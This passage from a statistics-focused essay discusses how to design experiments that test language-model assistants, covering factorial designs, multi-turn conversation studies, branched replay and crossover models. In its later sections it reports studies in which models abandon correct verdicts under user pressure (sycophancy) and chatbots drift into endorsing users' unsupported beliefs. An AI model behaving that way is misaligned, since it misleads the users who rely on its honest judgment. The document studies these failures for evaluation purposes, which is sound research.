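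Defenders of the design reply that the researcher should choose the control arm to match the deployment of interest. If nearly all of an operator's users say that the figures have been checked, the control arm should include that remark, and the deadline's effect in that deployment is 40 points. If only a tenth of them say so, equally often with and without a deadline, the average effect is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 points. A balanced factorial would give a main effect of 25 points because it weights both settings equally, which is right only if half the users make the remark. I think this is a good reply when there is one known deployment. It is less useful to a developer whose model will work under thousands of different system prompts, or to a researcher who wants to know what makes assistants miss errors in general.

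Their other reply is to add a combined arm when they suspect a joint effect. Daniel proposed small additions like this, first to separate the effects of single factors from interactions and then to estimate each interaction. If the two remarks acted independently, the rate with both would be 80 − 10 − 20 = 50%. The combined arm gives 20%, so the interaction lowers the rate by another 30 points. With seven factors, adding one arm with all seven changes makes 9 arms in total, compared with 128 for a full factorial. However, a gap between the predicted and observed rates would not show which factors were responsible, and interactions in opposite directions could cancel out.

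The extra arm also needs enough sessions. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that interactions take much larger samples to detect than main effects, and that estimates that reach significance are likely to be much too large. With 20 sessions in each of the four arms, the standard error of the interaction is about 20 points. An estimate must reach about 38 points to be significant at the 5% level, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true interaction of 30 points. With 100 sessions per arm, the standard error falls to about 9 points, and the researcher would detect the interaction more than nine times out of ten.

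## The case for testing every combination

In *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), Fisher argued that agricultural researchers should plan for combinations of factors from the start, rather than add them when a joint effect seemed likely. The paper appeared in the same journal and year as Russell's article, which advised asking one question at a time. Speed (1990) writes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Russell's article probably prompted Fisher's.

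Fisher thought the advice wholly mistaken. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) quotes him suggesting that Nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and that she often won't answer a single question until the experimenter has taken up another. In the spreadsheet example, the answer to a question about the deadline depends on whether the user has mentioned checking.

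Speed notes that in 1926 Fisher could not have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on his principles. By 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using those principles, and Frank Yates, a statistician at Rothamsted, could defend factorial designs with results from the station's fields.

Yates imagines a country that has just introduced a new crop. One experimenter tests fertilisers on the variety that seems best, while another compares varieties at a standard level of fertiliser. After three years, the second finds that a different variety is much better, so the fertiliser results apply to a variety that nobody will grow. The first can reply that the variety trials used a level of fertiliser that won't be recommended. If they had grown every variety at every level of fertiliser, they would know whether the varieties respond to it in the same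 way.

Suppose one team measures how deadlines affect an assistant under its current system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), while another team compares system prompts using requests without deadlines. If the developer then adopts a new system prompt, neither team will have measured the effect of deadlines under it.

### Main effects and the interaction

A factor's *main effect* is its effect averaged over the settings of the other factors. The four arms of the spreadsheet experiment measure the effect of the deadline (A) twice, once without the remark about checking (B) and once with it:

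Without B: 70 − 80 = −10 points

With B: 20 − 60 = −40 points

Main effect of A: (−10 − 40) / 2 = −25 points

The same four rates also measure the effect of the remark twice:

Without A: 60 − 80 = −20 points

With A: 20 − 70 = −50 points

Main effect of B: (−20 − 50) / 2 = −35 points

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of A, −40 − (−10) = −30 points. The difference between the two effects of B is the same, −50 − (−20) = −30 points.

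Yates defines the interaction as half of this difference, which would be −15 here. Halving it gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects. It also makes the separate effects easy to recover by subtracting or adding the interaction, so the deadline's effect is −25 − (−15) = −10 without the remark and −25 + (−15) = −40 with it. Adding both remarks changes the rate by the sum of the main effects, −25 − 35 = −60 points, whatever the interaction. Interactions from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same definition.

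A trial on peas at Biggleswade shows how these numbers can affect a decision. The table gives each treatment's total yield from six plots, in pounds.

| | No potash | Potash |
|---|---|---|
| No nitrogen | 317.3 | 307.5 |
| Nitrogen | 365.1 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it, so its main effect was 33.7. Potash lowered the yield by 23.9 on average. Both main effects were statistically significant but the interaction was not, so Yates recommended using the average effects unless other trials showed the same interaction. He added that if the interaction was real, an experimenter who ran single-factor trials and tested nitrogen only on plots with potash might have thought its effect trivial, which he called "a seriously erroneous judgment".

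### The gain in precision

If a researcher divides 240 sessions equally among the four arms, 120 have the deadline and 120 do not. Likewise, 120 have the remark about checking and 120 do not, so every session contributes to the estimates of both main effects. In the three-arm design, the 80 sessions with only the remark about checking contribute nothing to the estimate of the deadline's effect.

To put a number on the advantage, suppose that there are N sessions in total and that the outcome has the same variance s² in every arm. The mean of n independent sessions has variance s²/n, and the variance of a difference between two such means is the sum of their variances. A main effect in a balanced two-level factorial compares N/2 sessions with the other N/2, so its variance is

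s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N,

however many factors there are. A one-variable-per-arm design with k factors divides the sessions among k + 1 arms. Each comparison uses only two of them, with N/(k + 1) sessions apiece, so its variance is

2(k + 1)s²/N.

Since every comparison uses the control arm, a researcher can reduce the variance somewhat by making that arm larger. The best size is √k times that of each other arm, which gives a variance of (1 + √k)²s²/N. This is still more than 4s²/N with two or more factors. The table gives the variances as multiples of s²/N.

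| Number of factors | Factorial | One variable per arm, equal arms | One variable per arm, larger control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 4 | 26 | 19.9 |

The one-variable-per-arm design needs about 1.5 times as many sessions as the factorial to reach the same precision with two factors. With twelve factors it needs 6.5 times as many, or about five times as many with the larger control arm. For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is at most 0.25. At that value, 1,200 sessions with twelve factors give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points in a balanced factorial, 7.4 in equal single-variable arms, and 6.4 in single-variable arms with the larger control arm.

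Yates explains the gain with a weighing problem. Suppose someone has seven light objects and a scale that needs an empty reading to correct its zero point. The obvious method is to weigh each object alone and use an eighth reading for the empty scale. Yates instead weighs all seven together once and then seven different groups of three, so each object is on the scale in four of the eight weighings. An object's weight is estimated by subtracting the mean of the four weighings without it from the mean of the four with it. Every other object is present in two weighings of each set, so its weight cancels out. The estimates have a quarter of the variance of those from the obvious method, the same ratio as in the table's row for seven factors.

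If the factors interact, the precision formulas compare estimates of different quantities. A one-variable-per-arm design estimates the effect at the control setting more precisely than a factorial does, and its advantage grows with the number of factors. In a twelve-factor factorial, very few sessions would contain the bare request, so the researcher could estimate effects on it only by assuming that most interactions are negligible.

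### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations. Twelve such factors, as many as the UK AI Security Institute varied in one study, make 4,096 combinations. Much of the effort of testing them all would go into estimating interactions among three or more factors, which are usually small. According to the lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs*, these interactions make up 16 of the 31 effects that a full factorial with only five factors can estimate.

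A *fractional factorial* tests a balanced selection of the combinations. Suppose the spreadsheet experiment has a third factor, C, a request for bullet points that doesn't affect whether the assistant points out the error. There are now eight combinations, and a researcher might run four of them. In the table, + means a remark is present and − means it is absent. The B × C column is the product of the signs under B and C, and it shows which arms count positively towards the interaction between them.

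| Arm | A: deadline | B: figures checked | C: bullet points | B × C | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | + | − | − | + | 70% |
| B alone | − | + | − | − | 60% |
| C alone | − | − | + | − | 80% |
| All three | + | + | + | + | 20% |

The columns for A and B × C are identical, so the calculation for the main effect of A, (70 + 20)/2 − (60 + 80)/2 = −25, is also the calculation for the B-by-C interaction, and it gives the sum of the two effects. Here the interaction is zero, so −25 is the deadline's true effect, but we couldn't tell that from the four rates alone. Statisticians call two effects that a design cannot separate *aliases*.

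The estimate for C is (80 + 20)/2 − (70 + 60)/2 = −15 points, although the request for bullet points has no effect. This happens because C is aliased with the A-by-B interaction, which is −15 in Yates's halved form. *What's Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs*, from the software company Stat-Ease, gives a similar case. A factor's effect of −1 is aliased with another effect of −21.5, so the half-fraction estimate is −22.5, and a program may label the whole amount with the factor's name.

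A researcher who uses this half-fraction must assume that interactions are small compared with the main effects. The NIST handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* calls this the "sparsity of effects" assumption. A one-variable-per-arm design for three factors also has four arms, and it would correctly show that asking for bullet points makes no difference when the other remarks are absent. Its effect estimates are less precise, with a variance of 8s²/N, twice that of the half-fraction. But with the half-fraction, the researcher can credit a change to the wrong factor if the factors interact.

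If an estimate looks suspicious, the researcher can run the other half of the combinations, as NIST suggests. In the example, these are the control arm and the three pairs of remarks, with rates of 80% for the control, 20% for A and B, 70% for A and C, and 60% for B and C. The estimated effect of C from this half is (70 + 60)/2 − (80 + 20)/2 = +15. The average of the two halves' estimates is zero, which is C's true effect, and half the difference between them is the A-by-B interaction of −15. If the second half runs on a later day, the researcher should rerun some of the original arms at the same time.

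Fractions of larger designs can separate main effects from two-factor interactions. In the typical quarter-fraction of a six-factor design, which has 16 arms instead of 64, NIST lists main effects as aliases of three-factor interactions. Some two-factor interactions are still aliases of each other, so the researcher may learn that a pair of remarks matters but not which pair. Yates's scheme for measuring seven objects in eight weighings uses a much smaller fraction, 8 of 128 combinations. This is safe for weights because they add up, but Yates warned that cases in which interactions are certainly negligible are "rather rare".

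### Drawing the levels at random

Instead of choosing a fraction, the researcher can have a program include or omit each factor independently in every session, with equal probability. With twelve factors and 1,200 sessions, most of the 4,096 combinations will never occur, but each factor will be present in about 600 sessions and each pair of factors will be present together in about 300. This plan has no fixed aliases. The correlation between one factor and the product of two others is zero on average, and with 1,200 sessions it is typically about 0.03 in either direction.

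Chance will still leave small imbalances, and with twelve factors varying at once the researcher needs a way to estimate all the effects together. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual method is *logistic regression*. It works with odds, the probability p that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the control arm the assistant points out the error 80% of the time, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Let a be 1 if the deadline is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b in the same way for the remark about checking. Without an interaction, the model is

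log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_A·a + β_B·b.

With an interaction, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_A·a + β_B·b + β_AB·a·b.

The last term is zero unless both remarks are present. The fitted rates in the table come from the model without that term, with equal numbers of sessions in the four arms.

| Arm | True rate | Odds | Rate fitted without an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 4.00 | 86% |
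| A alone | 70% | 2.33 | 64% |
| B alone | 60% | 1.50 | 54% |
| Both | 20% | 0.25 | 26% |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an *odds ratio*, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds. In the model with the interaction, the odds ratio for the deadline is 2.33/4 = 0.58 when the user has not mentioned checking. The interaction multiplies this by 0.29, so the odds ratio is 0.17 when the user has mentioned checking. The simpler model gives an odds ratio of about 0.30 in both situations, which overstates the deadline's effect when the user has not mentioned checking and understates it when they have. Its predicted rates are also off by about six percentage points in all four arms.

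An odds ratio of 0.58 here means that the rate falls from 80% to 70%, which is 88% of its former value, not 58%. If the researcher codes the levels as 0 and 1, β_A in the model with the interaction is the effect of the deadline when the other remark is absent, which readers can mistake for the main effect. If the researcher codes the levels as −½ and +½, β_A becomes the average effect on the log odds, and the odds ratio becomes 0.31.

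Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. If the two remarks acted independently, the rate with both would be 50% when effects are measured in percentage points and about 47% when they are measured on the odds. A true rate of 47% would therefore be a small interaction in percentage points and no interaction on the odds. Yates made the same point about crop yields, where the rule that effects add up is "provisionally imposed by the statistician". The 20% rate in the example is far below both predictions, so the conclusion is the same on either scale.

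### Proposals for testing language models

*Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis* (Powers, Baldini and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that test whether a language model treats social groups differently. Earlier analyses typically compared one to three factors at a time in tables and heatmaps, without tests that account for many factors. Powers and colleagues sort the factors into three types. Domain factors describe the subject of the question, prompt factors describe how the question is put, and model factors cover the model and its settings.

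Powers and colleagues start with a coverage analysis, which shows how the benchmark's questions cover these factors. A later analysis cannot make up for missing combinations. If a benchmark asked about one group only in questions on hiring and another only in questions on housing, nobody could separate the effect of the group from that of the topic. The researchers then examine how interactions between factors contribute to bias, and measure bias in subgroups. They demonstrate the method on the SocialStigmaQA benchmark.

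Military testers face a broader problem, because they have to judge whether a whole system helps people do their work. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) sees a gap between the usual tests of language models and the US Department of Defense's scientific standards for its own testing. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, lists factors for testing systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The factors cover the users, their tasks, the documents, the software and the answers. One is the time available for the task, with the levels "less than typical", "typical" and "more than typical". Another is whether the prompt contains a factual error, which the model could correct only by contradicting the user.

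Even a simple system has too many factors for an evaluator to test them all. The entry for typing errors alone crosses three kinds of word with seven kinds of error, which makes 21 combinations even without varying the number of errors. O'Brien therefore tells evaluators to choose factors based on how people will use the system, what stakeholders need and what resources are available. She also recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test after each update. For outcomes scored as success or failure, she requires independent trials and tells evaluators to check that the context window carries nothing from one prompt to the next, a requirement that fresh sessions meet. Her article is a guide to planning such tests and reports no experiment, so it does not show how much a factorial experiment would reveal about a real system.

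### Cost, odd combinations and harder results

A design with 4,096 arms need not cost much more than one with 13, because the number of sessions determines most of the cost and a researcher can spread the same 1,200 sessions over either design. Each session in the larger design provides evidence about every factor, which helps more when sessions are expensive. The larger design does take more preparation, because someone has to write pieces of text that fit together in any combination and check a sample of the assembled prompts. O'Brien accepts that designing such tests takes a substantial investment at the start, but replies that testers can reuse the design to monitor a system over time.

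The statistician John Wishart, a contemporary of Yates, objected on grounds of efficiency that a complex experiment needs larger blocks of land, and soil varies more across a large block, which makes comparisons noisier. Yates calculated that, with three fertilisers at three levels on 54 plots, the factorial would still be 50% more efficient for the main effects even if plots in three separate small trials had half the error variance. Language model experiments avoid this problem because adding arms does not make a single session noisier.

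Yates conceded that factorial experiments are more vulnerable to accidents, because losing a large part of one block affects the results of the whole repetition. He advised against very complex designs where natural hazards are serious. A researcher testing a language model can usually rerun a session lost to a network fault. If the provider might retire the model partway through, the researcher can work in complete batches, as in the DeepSeek experiment, so that the finished batches are still balanced.

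Some combinations make no sense, such as a prompt that says both that the summary is due in an hour and that there is no hurry. The simplest remedy is to make the two statements levels of one factor, so that they never occur together. Other factors only have meaning when something else is present. Yates crossed three amounts of nitrogen, one of them zero, with three chemical forms of it. The three plots without nitrogen were identical, so the nine combinations gave only seven distinct treatments. An experiment that crosses the length of a deadline, including no deadline, with the person who sets it would have the same kind of duplicates, and the researcher has to analyse them as one arm. The researcher can also exclude a combination, but the two factors will then be correlated, and the researcher cannot estimate how they interact in the missing cell.

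A combination may also make sense but be rare, as when only a tenth of users say that the figures have been checked. The researcher can bias the coin so that the remark appears in a tenth of the sessions, and the average effect of the deadline will then match that deployment. This makes the estimate of the remark's own effect less precise, raising its variance from 4s²/N to about 11s²/N. The researcher can instead keep the balanced design and reweight the results afterwards, and can then also estimate the average for a different set of users.

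The results of a factorial are also harder to read than a list of comparisons with one control arm. The main effect of −25 points is an average that matches neither of the two situations in which a user might mention a deadline. Twelve factors have 66 possible interactions between pairs, and even if none were real, about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers can limit this problem by naming beforehand the few interactions they want to test and treating any others as leads for a new experiment. Where two factors do interact, Yates would report the effect of each one with and without the other. For the spreadsheet, that means printing all four rates beside the averages, so that readers can see both the fall from 60% to 20% and the fall from 80% to 70%.

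## The case for testing within one continuing conversation

The two designs described so far start every session with the request under study, but many real requests come later in a conversation. A user may work on a spreadsheet with an assistant for half an hour before asking for the summary, and may mention early on that a colleague has checked the figures. A factorial experiment with twelve factors in the opening message would not measure the effect of those earlier exchanges. Researchers who prefer to test within a conversation think such experiments leave out much of what makes models fail.

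Some failures, such as breaking program behaviour that was correct at an earlier turn, cannot occur in a single exchange. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) follows six models through eight-turn conversations in which the user keeps changing the requirements for a program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the 542 tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. First-turn performance was also a poor guide to later performance. DeepSeek-V3 started below GPT-4o but passed more of the regression tests at the eighth turn (75.8% against 72.4%).

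### A task split over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do when a user reveals a task bit by bit. Their conference paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first circulated in 2025. They split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one piece per turn. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

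The study has two single-turn arms for comparison. One gives the original instruction, and the other lists all the shards in a single message. The second arm keeps the rewording but has no earlier turns, so it tests whether the rewording alone lowers scores. The study covered 15 models and six tasks, with about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table gives the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, out of 100.

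| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, splitting the instruction over several turns lowered the score by an average of 39% relative to the single-turn score. Listing the shards in one message lowered it by only about 5%. That loss is small partly because the team discarded any instruction whose listed shards scored below 80% of the original in a trial run, but this filter cannot explain the much larger loss over several turns. The scoring also favoured the split conversations, since a model could answer at every turn and received credit for its best attempt.

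Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, which measures its good runs, fell by about 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller experiment on 31 instructions, GPT-4o's gap rose from 19 points to 49 when the user split the task into two messages, and splitting it further made less difference.

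Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too early and then rely on their own mistakes. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model's first attempt came in the first fifth, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. But the study did not control when a model answered, and whatever made it answer early might also have made it fail. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests the idea more directly by deleting the model's earlier replies from split maths conversations. Performance partly recovers, so those replies account for some of the loss.

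Laban and colleagues recommend that users who are stuck open a new conversation and give all the requirements in one message. The single-message arm supports this advice, since it gives the same information in a fresh session and scores nearly as well as the original instruction. In another arm, a final message in the old conversation repeated all the shards and asked for another attempt. Scores improved but stayed below those of the single-turn arms. The final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, so the remaining gap could come from the history or from the criticism.

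The 15 models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where the user's aims change, and reports losses of up to roughly 30% of single-turn accuracy. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that letting a model retrieve documents improves its answers but does not close the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance, and the retrieval method with the best single-turn results loses the most over several turns. Laban and colleagues, who used simulated users, describe their experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural conversation, and limited it to English text and tasks with an analytical solution.

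These results support the view that conversation history affects a model's behaviour. But Laban and colleagues got theirs by running each conversation as a separate session, putting whole sessions into arms, and comparing the arms on the same tasks, not by comparing early turns with late ones.

### Comparing a subject with itself

Another argument for continuing one conversation comes from research on people. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a deadline makes proofreaders miss errors. Some people are much better proofreaders than others, so using different people in each condition adds noise to the comparison. Testing each person both with and without the deadline removes that noise, because each person brings the same skill to both conditions. This is the within-subject design mentioned earlier, also called a *repeated-measures* design in psychology.

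Let σ_b² be the variance between people and σ_w² the variance between one person's repeated attempts, and suppose that the deadline affects everyone equally. With n measurements in each condition, the variance of the estimated effect is

2(σ_b² + σ_w²)/n for separate groups, and

2σ_w²/n for the same people in both conditions.

If people differ enough that σ_b² is three times σ_w², the repeated-measures design needs only a quarter as many measurements for the same precision.

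Fresh sessions of one model do not differ in this way, so σ_b² is zero and the two formulas give the same answer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) makes a related point about its simulated participants. Each is a separately seeded run of one model, so the runs differ in their stimuli, trial order and random sampling, but not in the way members of a population do.

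Tasks do vary, but a researcher can use the same tasks in both arms without continuing a conversation. Suppose half the spreadsheets contain an obvious error, which the assistant catches 95% of the time without a deadline and 85% with one. The other half contain a subtle error, which it catches 65% and 55% of the time. The averages are again 80% and 70%. Running every spreadsheet once in each arm, always in a fresh session, makes the variance of the estimated effect about 12% smaller than drawing different spreadsheets for the two arms.

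Two answers in one conversation will often be more alike than this, but only because the model can read the first when it writes the second. If the model always repeated its first answer, the answers with and without the deadline would never differ. The researcher would estimate an effect of exactly zero, with no apparent sampling error, when the true effect is 10 points.

### History as a factor

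A researcher can study history by making it one of the factors. In the spreadsheet experiment, the summary request could either open the session or follow ten routine exchanges about the same file. Crossing this with the deadline gives four arms, with invented rates again:

| | No deadline | Deadline | Effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request opens the session | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
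| Request follows ten exchanges | 75% | 45% | −30 points |

In this example, a researcher who tested only opening messages would badly underestimate how a deadline affects an assistant in the middle of a working session. Each conversation still belongs to one arm throughout, so no session with a deadline contains an answer from a session without one. Another arm with ten exchanges of about the same length on an unrelated subject would help show whether the content of the history matters or only its length.

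When several answers are scored in each conversation, the unit of analysis is the conversation. These answers share a history, so they provide less information than the same number from separate conversations. If each conversation provides m scored answers, and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent answers. With 60 conversations, ten scored answers in each and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7. The 600 answers then provide about as much information as 162 independent ones, and a researcher who ignored the correlation would report a standard error about half the correct size.

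Liu, Zheng and colleagues analysed whole conversations in this way in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They were concerned that a chatbot might gradually come to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. They wrote nine synthetic personas and ran each through a twelve-turn conversation under three policies, making 27 conversations in total. The policies were periodic reminders that ground the chatbot, a single safety framing, and no intervention. The researchers then removed the intervention text, and two OpenAI models scored each conversation as a whole on a scale from −1 to 4.

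Periodic grounding lowered the endorsement score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The pilot did not detect a difference between periodic grounding and the single framing. The p-value for the main comparison was 0.0078, close to the minimum of 2/512 (about 0.004) for a two-sided test of this kind with nine pairs. Treating all 324 turns as separate observations could have produced a much smaller p-value from the same nine personas.

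The personas and judges in this pilot were artificial, and the masking was imperfect. A classifier identified the policy from the remaining text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the judges might also have responded to differences in style. The pilot compared policies within long conversations and had no arm that put the same final message in a fresh session, so it cannot show how much of the endorsement came from the history.

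Marks and Vollberg varied whether the model saw its earlier trials and answers. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 to +50. In one condition, each amount had its own prompt. In the *memory* condition, each prompt also contained the model's previous trials and answers. In a third condition, the model rated all the amounts together. Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, completed all three conditions, with a separate set of 30 runs for each.

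The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. A power of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating. For gains, Kimi's power was 0.20 with separate prompts, so doubling a win raised its rating by about 15%. The power was 0.56 with memory (an increase of about 47%) and 0.96 when Kimi rated the amounts together (about 95%). With separate prompts, Kimi also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, but with memory this difference was no longer statistically significant. A test of how Kimi values money would therefore give different results with and without a history.

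The average also hides much variation between runs. With memory, some runs produced almost straight lines, and others jumped to a high rating for even small amounts. Marks and Vollberg calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs, which accounts for the dependence between ratings in the same history. They acknowledge that the memory condition also lengthened the prompt, although they see no obvious reason why length alone would straighten the curve. An equally long history without ratings would test whether it does.

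### Branched replay

Assigning conversations to arms measures the average effect of a kind of history. To find out what mattered in a particular conversation, a researcher can use *branched replay*, which means copying the transcript up to a chosen point, changing one element, and letting each copy continue separately. The developer's program can send the model an edited history as easily as a real one.

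Suppose a user has worked with the assistant on the spreadsheet for several exchanges, has mentioned that a colleague checked the figures, and then asks for a summary within the hour. The assistant misses the error. The researcher saves everything before the summary request and sends it with the deadline in one branch and without it in the other, perhaps 100 times each. For a saved history h, the effect of the deadline is

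P(E | h, deadline) − P(E | h, no deadline),

where E is still that the assistant points out the error. Both branches share every earlier word, so differences between histories cannot affect the comparison.

The researcher needs the unchanged branch because they chose this transcript for its bad ending. If the assistant misses the error in only 30% of unchanged replays, a single run without the deadline will probably go well even if the deadline has no effect.

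Changing earlier messages takes more care. If the researcher deletes the remark about checking but keeps the assistant's reply, "Good, then I'll take the totals as given", the information is still in the context. Deleting both leaves a coherent transcript and measures the exchange's effect with the later messages held fixed. Deleting the remark and regenerating everything after it measures the remark's full effect, including any change in the assistant's later replies. The user's side of the new conversation then has to come from a fixed script or a simulated user.

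Replaying a single transcript measures the deadline's effect only for that transcript, however many replays the researcher runs. Suppose the assistant catches the error in roughly 70% of replays without the deadline and 40% with it, and the effect varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the researcher replays one transcript 120 times in each branch, the standard error is about 6 points for that transcript's effect but about 21 points for the average effect across transcripts. Replaying 120 transcripts once in each branch also takes 240 replays, but it reduces the standard error of the average effect to about 6 points.

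Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used short replays of this kind to study how models respond when a user disagrees. Each replay contains a question, an answer already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The control omits only the user's line. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged it acceptable to pour water on a wound to clean it, as it did in all 21 of its trial answers. It kept that verdict in the control but changed it when the user said they were fairly confident the action was wrong.

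The wording of the user's line changed which models looked most easily swayed. On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, while "I don't think your answer is right" raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The control also showed that when a model had given an answer it rarely gives, many of its changes had little to do with pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about 39% of such answers even when the user agreed with them, so many of these changes were returns to the model's usual answer.

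Replay can also isolate the effect of parts of the model's own earlier text. On 21 arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's previous answer with a correct one, showing either the full working or only the result. Pressure from the user raised the rate at which the model abandoned the correct answer by 4 to 6 points with the working and by 17 to 32 points without it. For two of the user's messages, replacing the working with filler of the same length, which only claimed that the work had been checked, gave between a third and three quarters of the same protection. Some of the working's benefit therefore came from its length and form.

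The researchers also audited the replays. Swapping the saved answer for another of the model's own answers with the same usual verdict made little difference, and the largest shift in 30 comparisons was 4.6 points. Reversing the order of the options in the original question detectably changed the effect of pressure in 5 of 60 comparisons, never by more than 8.5 points. They found a serious problem when they sent identical prompts to Gemini 3.5 Flash again. One of its effects had shifted by 29 points, so they collected those results again. Branches should therefore run in parallel, like any other arms.

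A visible transcript may also be incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons in hidden text before it answers, and a replay cannot include that text. Huang and Zhang could attach an encrypted record of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. On the six questions where Astra was least certain, it changed its verdict under pressure in 8 of 360 replies without the record and in none with it. Six questions are too few to settle whether the record matters.

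### Successive turns as arms

Even so, the turns of a single conversation are not separate arms, because a sequential design confounds each new condition with its position in the conversation and with the text before it.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is a benchmark of real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 two turns later, over 238 conversations. The earlier conversation may have made its answers worse, or the follow-up questions may simply have been harder. At the next turn the score rose to 61.4, but only 109 of the conversations lasted that long, and their questions may have been easier. To measure the effect of the earlier conversation, a researcher could ask the same follow-up question in two arms, one that includes that conversation and one that uses a fresh session with only the facts needed to answer the question.

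Those who favour continuing conversations are therefore right about what researchers should study, but the comparison still has to be between separate conversations or separate branches. People still disagree about how much of an experiment to devote to histories, and which ones to use. Long histories take a lot of computation to produce. In a twelve-exchange conversation, the model reads the first exchange twelve times, the second eleven times and so on, for a total of about 78 exchanges. Each new answer branched from a saved transcript requires reading only about twelve, so a researcher can run many more comparisons by saving a varied set of conversations and branching from their last few turns. This works when the cause is near the end of the conversation. When a failure builds up gradually, as in the programming conversations, the researcher has to run whole conversations in every arm.

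## How much earlier turns change later answers

When a researcher has put two conditions into one conversation, running half of the conversations in the opposite order removes some of the error in the comparison, but not all of it. Medical researchers and psychologists call this a *crossover* design because each participant crosses from one condition to the other.

### The crossover model

The model treats the score of each answer as a sum:

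score = baseline + position effect + condition effect + carryover from the previous condition

The baseline is the control condition's score in a fresh session. The position effect is the change in an answer's score from coming second, regardless of which condition came first. Carryover is the further change that depends on which condition came first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the spreadsheet assistant points out the error in 80% of fresh control sessions. The remark that the figures were already checked (condition B) lowers this rate by 20 points, and being the second request in a session lowers it by 5. An earlier control request raises the rate by 15 points, because the assistant has usually described the error once and can repeat it. An earlier request with the remark raises it by only 5, because the assistant found the error less often.

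| Order | First answer | Second answer | Apparent effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, then B | 80 | 80 − 20 − 5 + 15 = 70 | 70 − 80 = −10 |
| B, then control | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 5 + 5 = 80 | 60 − 80 = −20 |

The two orders average −15, but the true effect is −20. To see where the error comes from, write τ for the effect of B, π for the position effect, and λ_C and λ_B for the carryover after control and after B. The apparent effects are then

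Control first: τ + π + λ_C

B first: τ − π − λ_B

Average: τ + (λ_C − λ_B)/2

Averaging the two orders cancels the position effect, but it cancels carryover only if carryover is the same after both conditions. Here half the difference, (15 − 5)/2 = 5 points, remains in the average. The B-first order happens to give the right answer because its 5 points of carryover offset the 5-point position effect, but a researcher could not tell that from the data.

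Comparing only the first answers in the same conversations (60 with 80) gives an unbiased estimate of −20, because no earlier turns could have affected them. But a researcher who uses only the first answers is in effect running fresh sessions and generating second answers that go unused.

The researcher can at least use the second answers to detect unequal carryover. The two scores add up to 150 when control comes first and 140 when B comes first. Both sums contain the same baseline, position effect and condition effect, so the difference of 10 is λ_C − λ_B. But this test is weak. With 100 conversations in each order, the difference has a standard error of about 9 points if the two answers in a conversation vary independently. The researcher would need about 600 conversations in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

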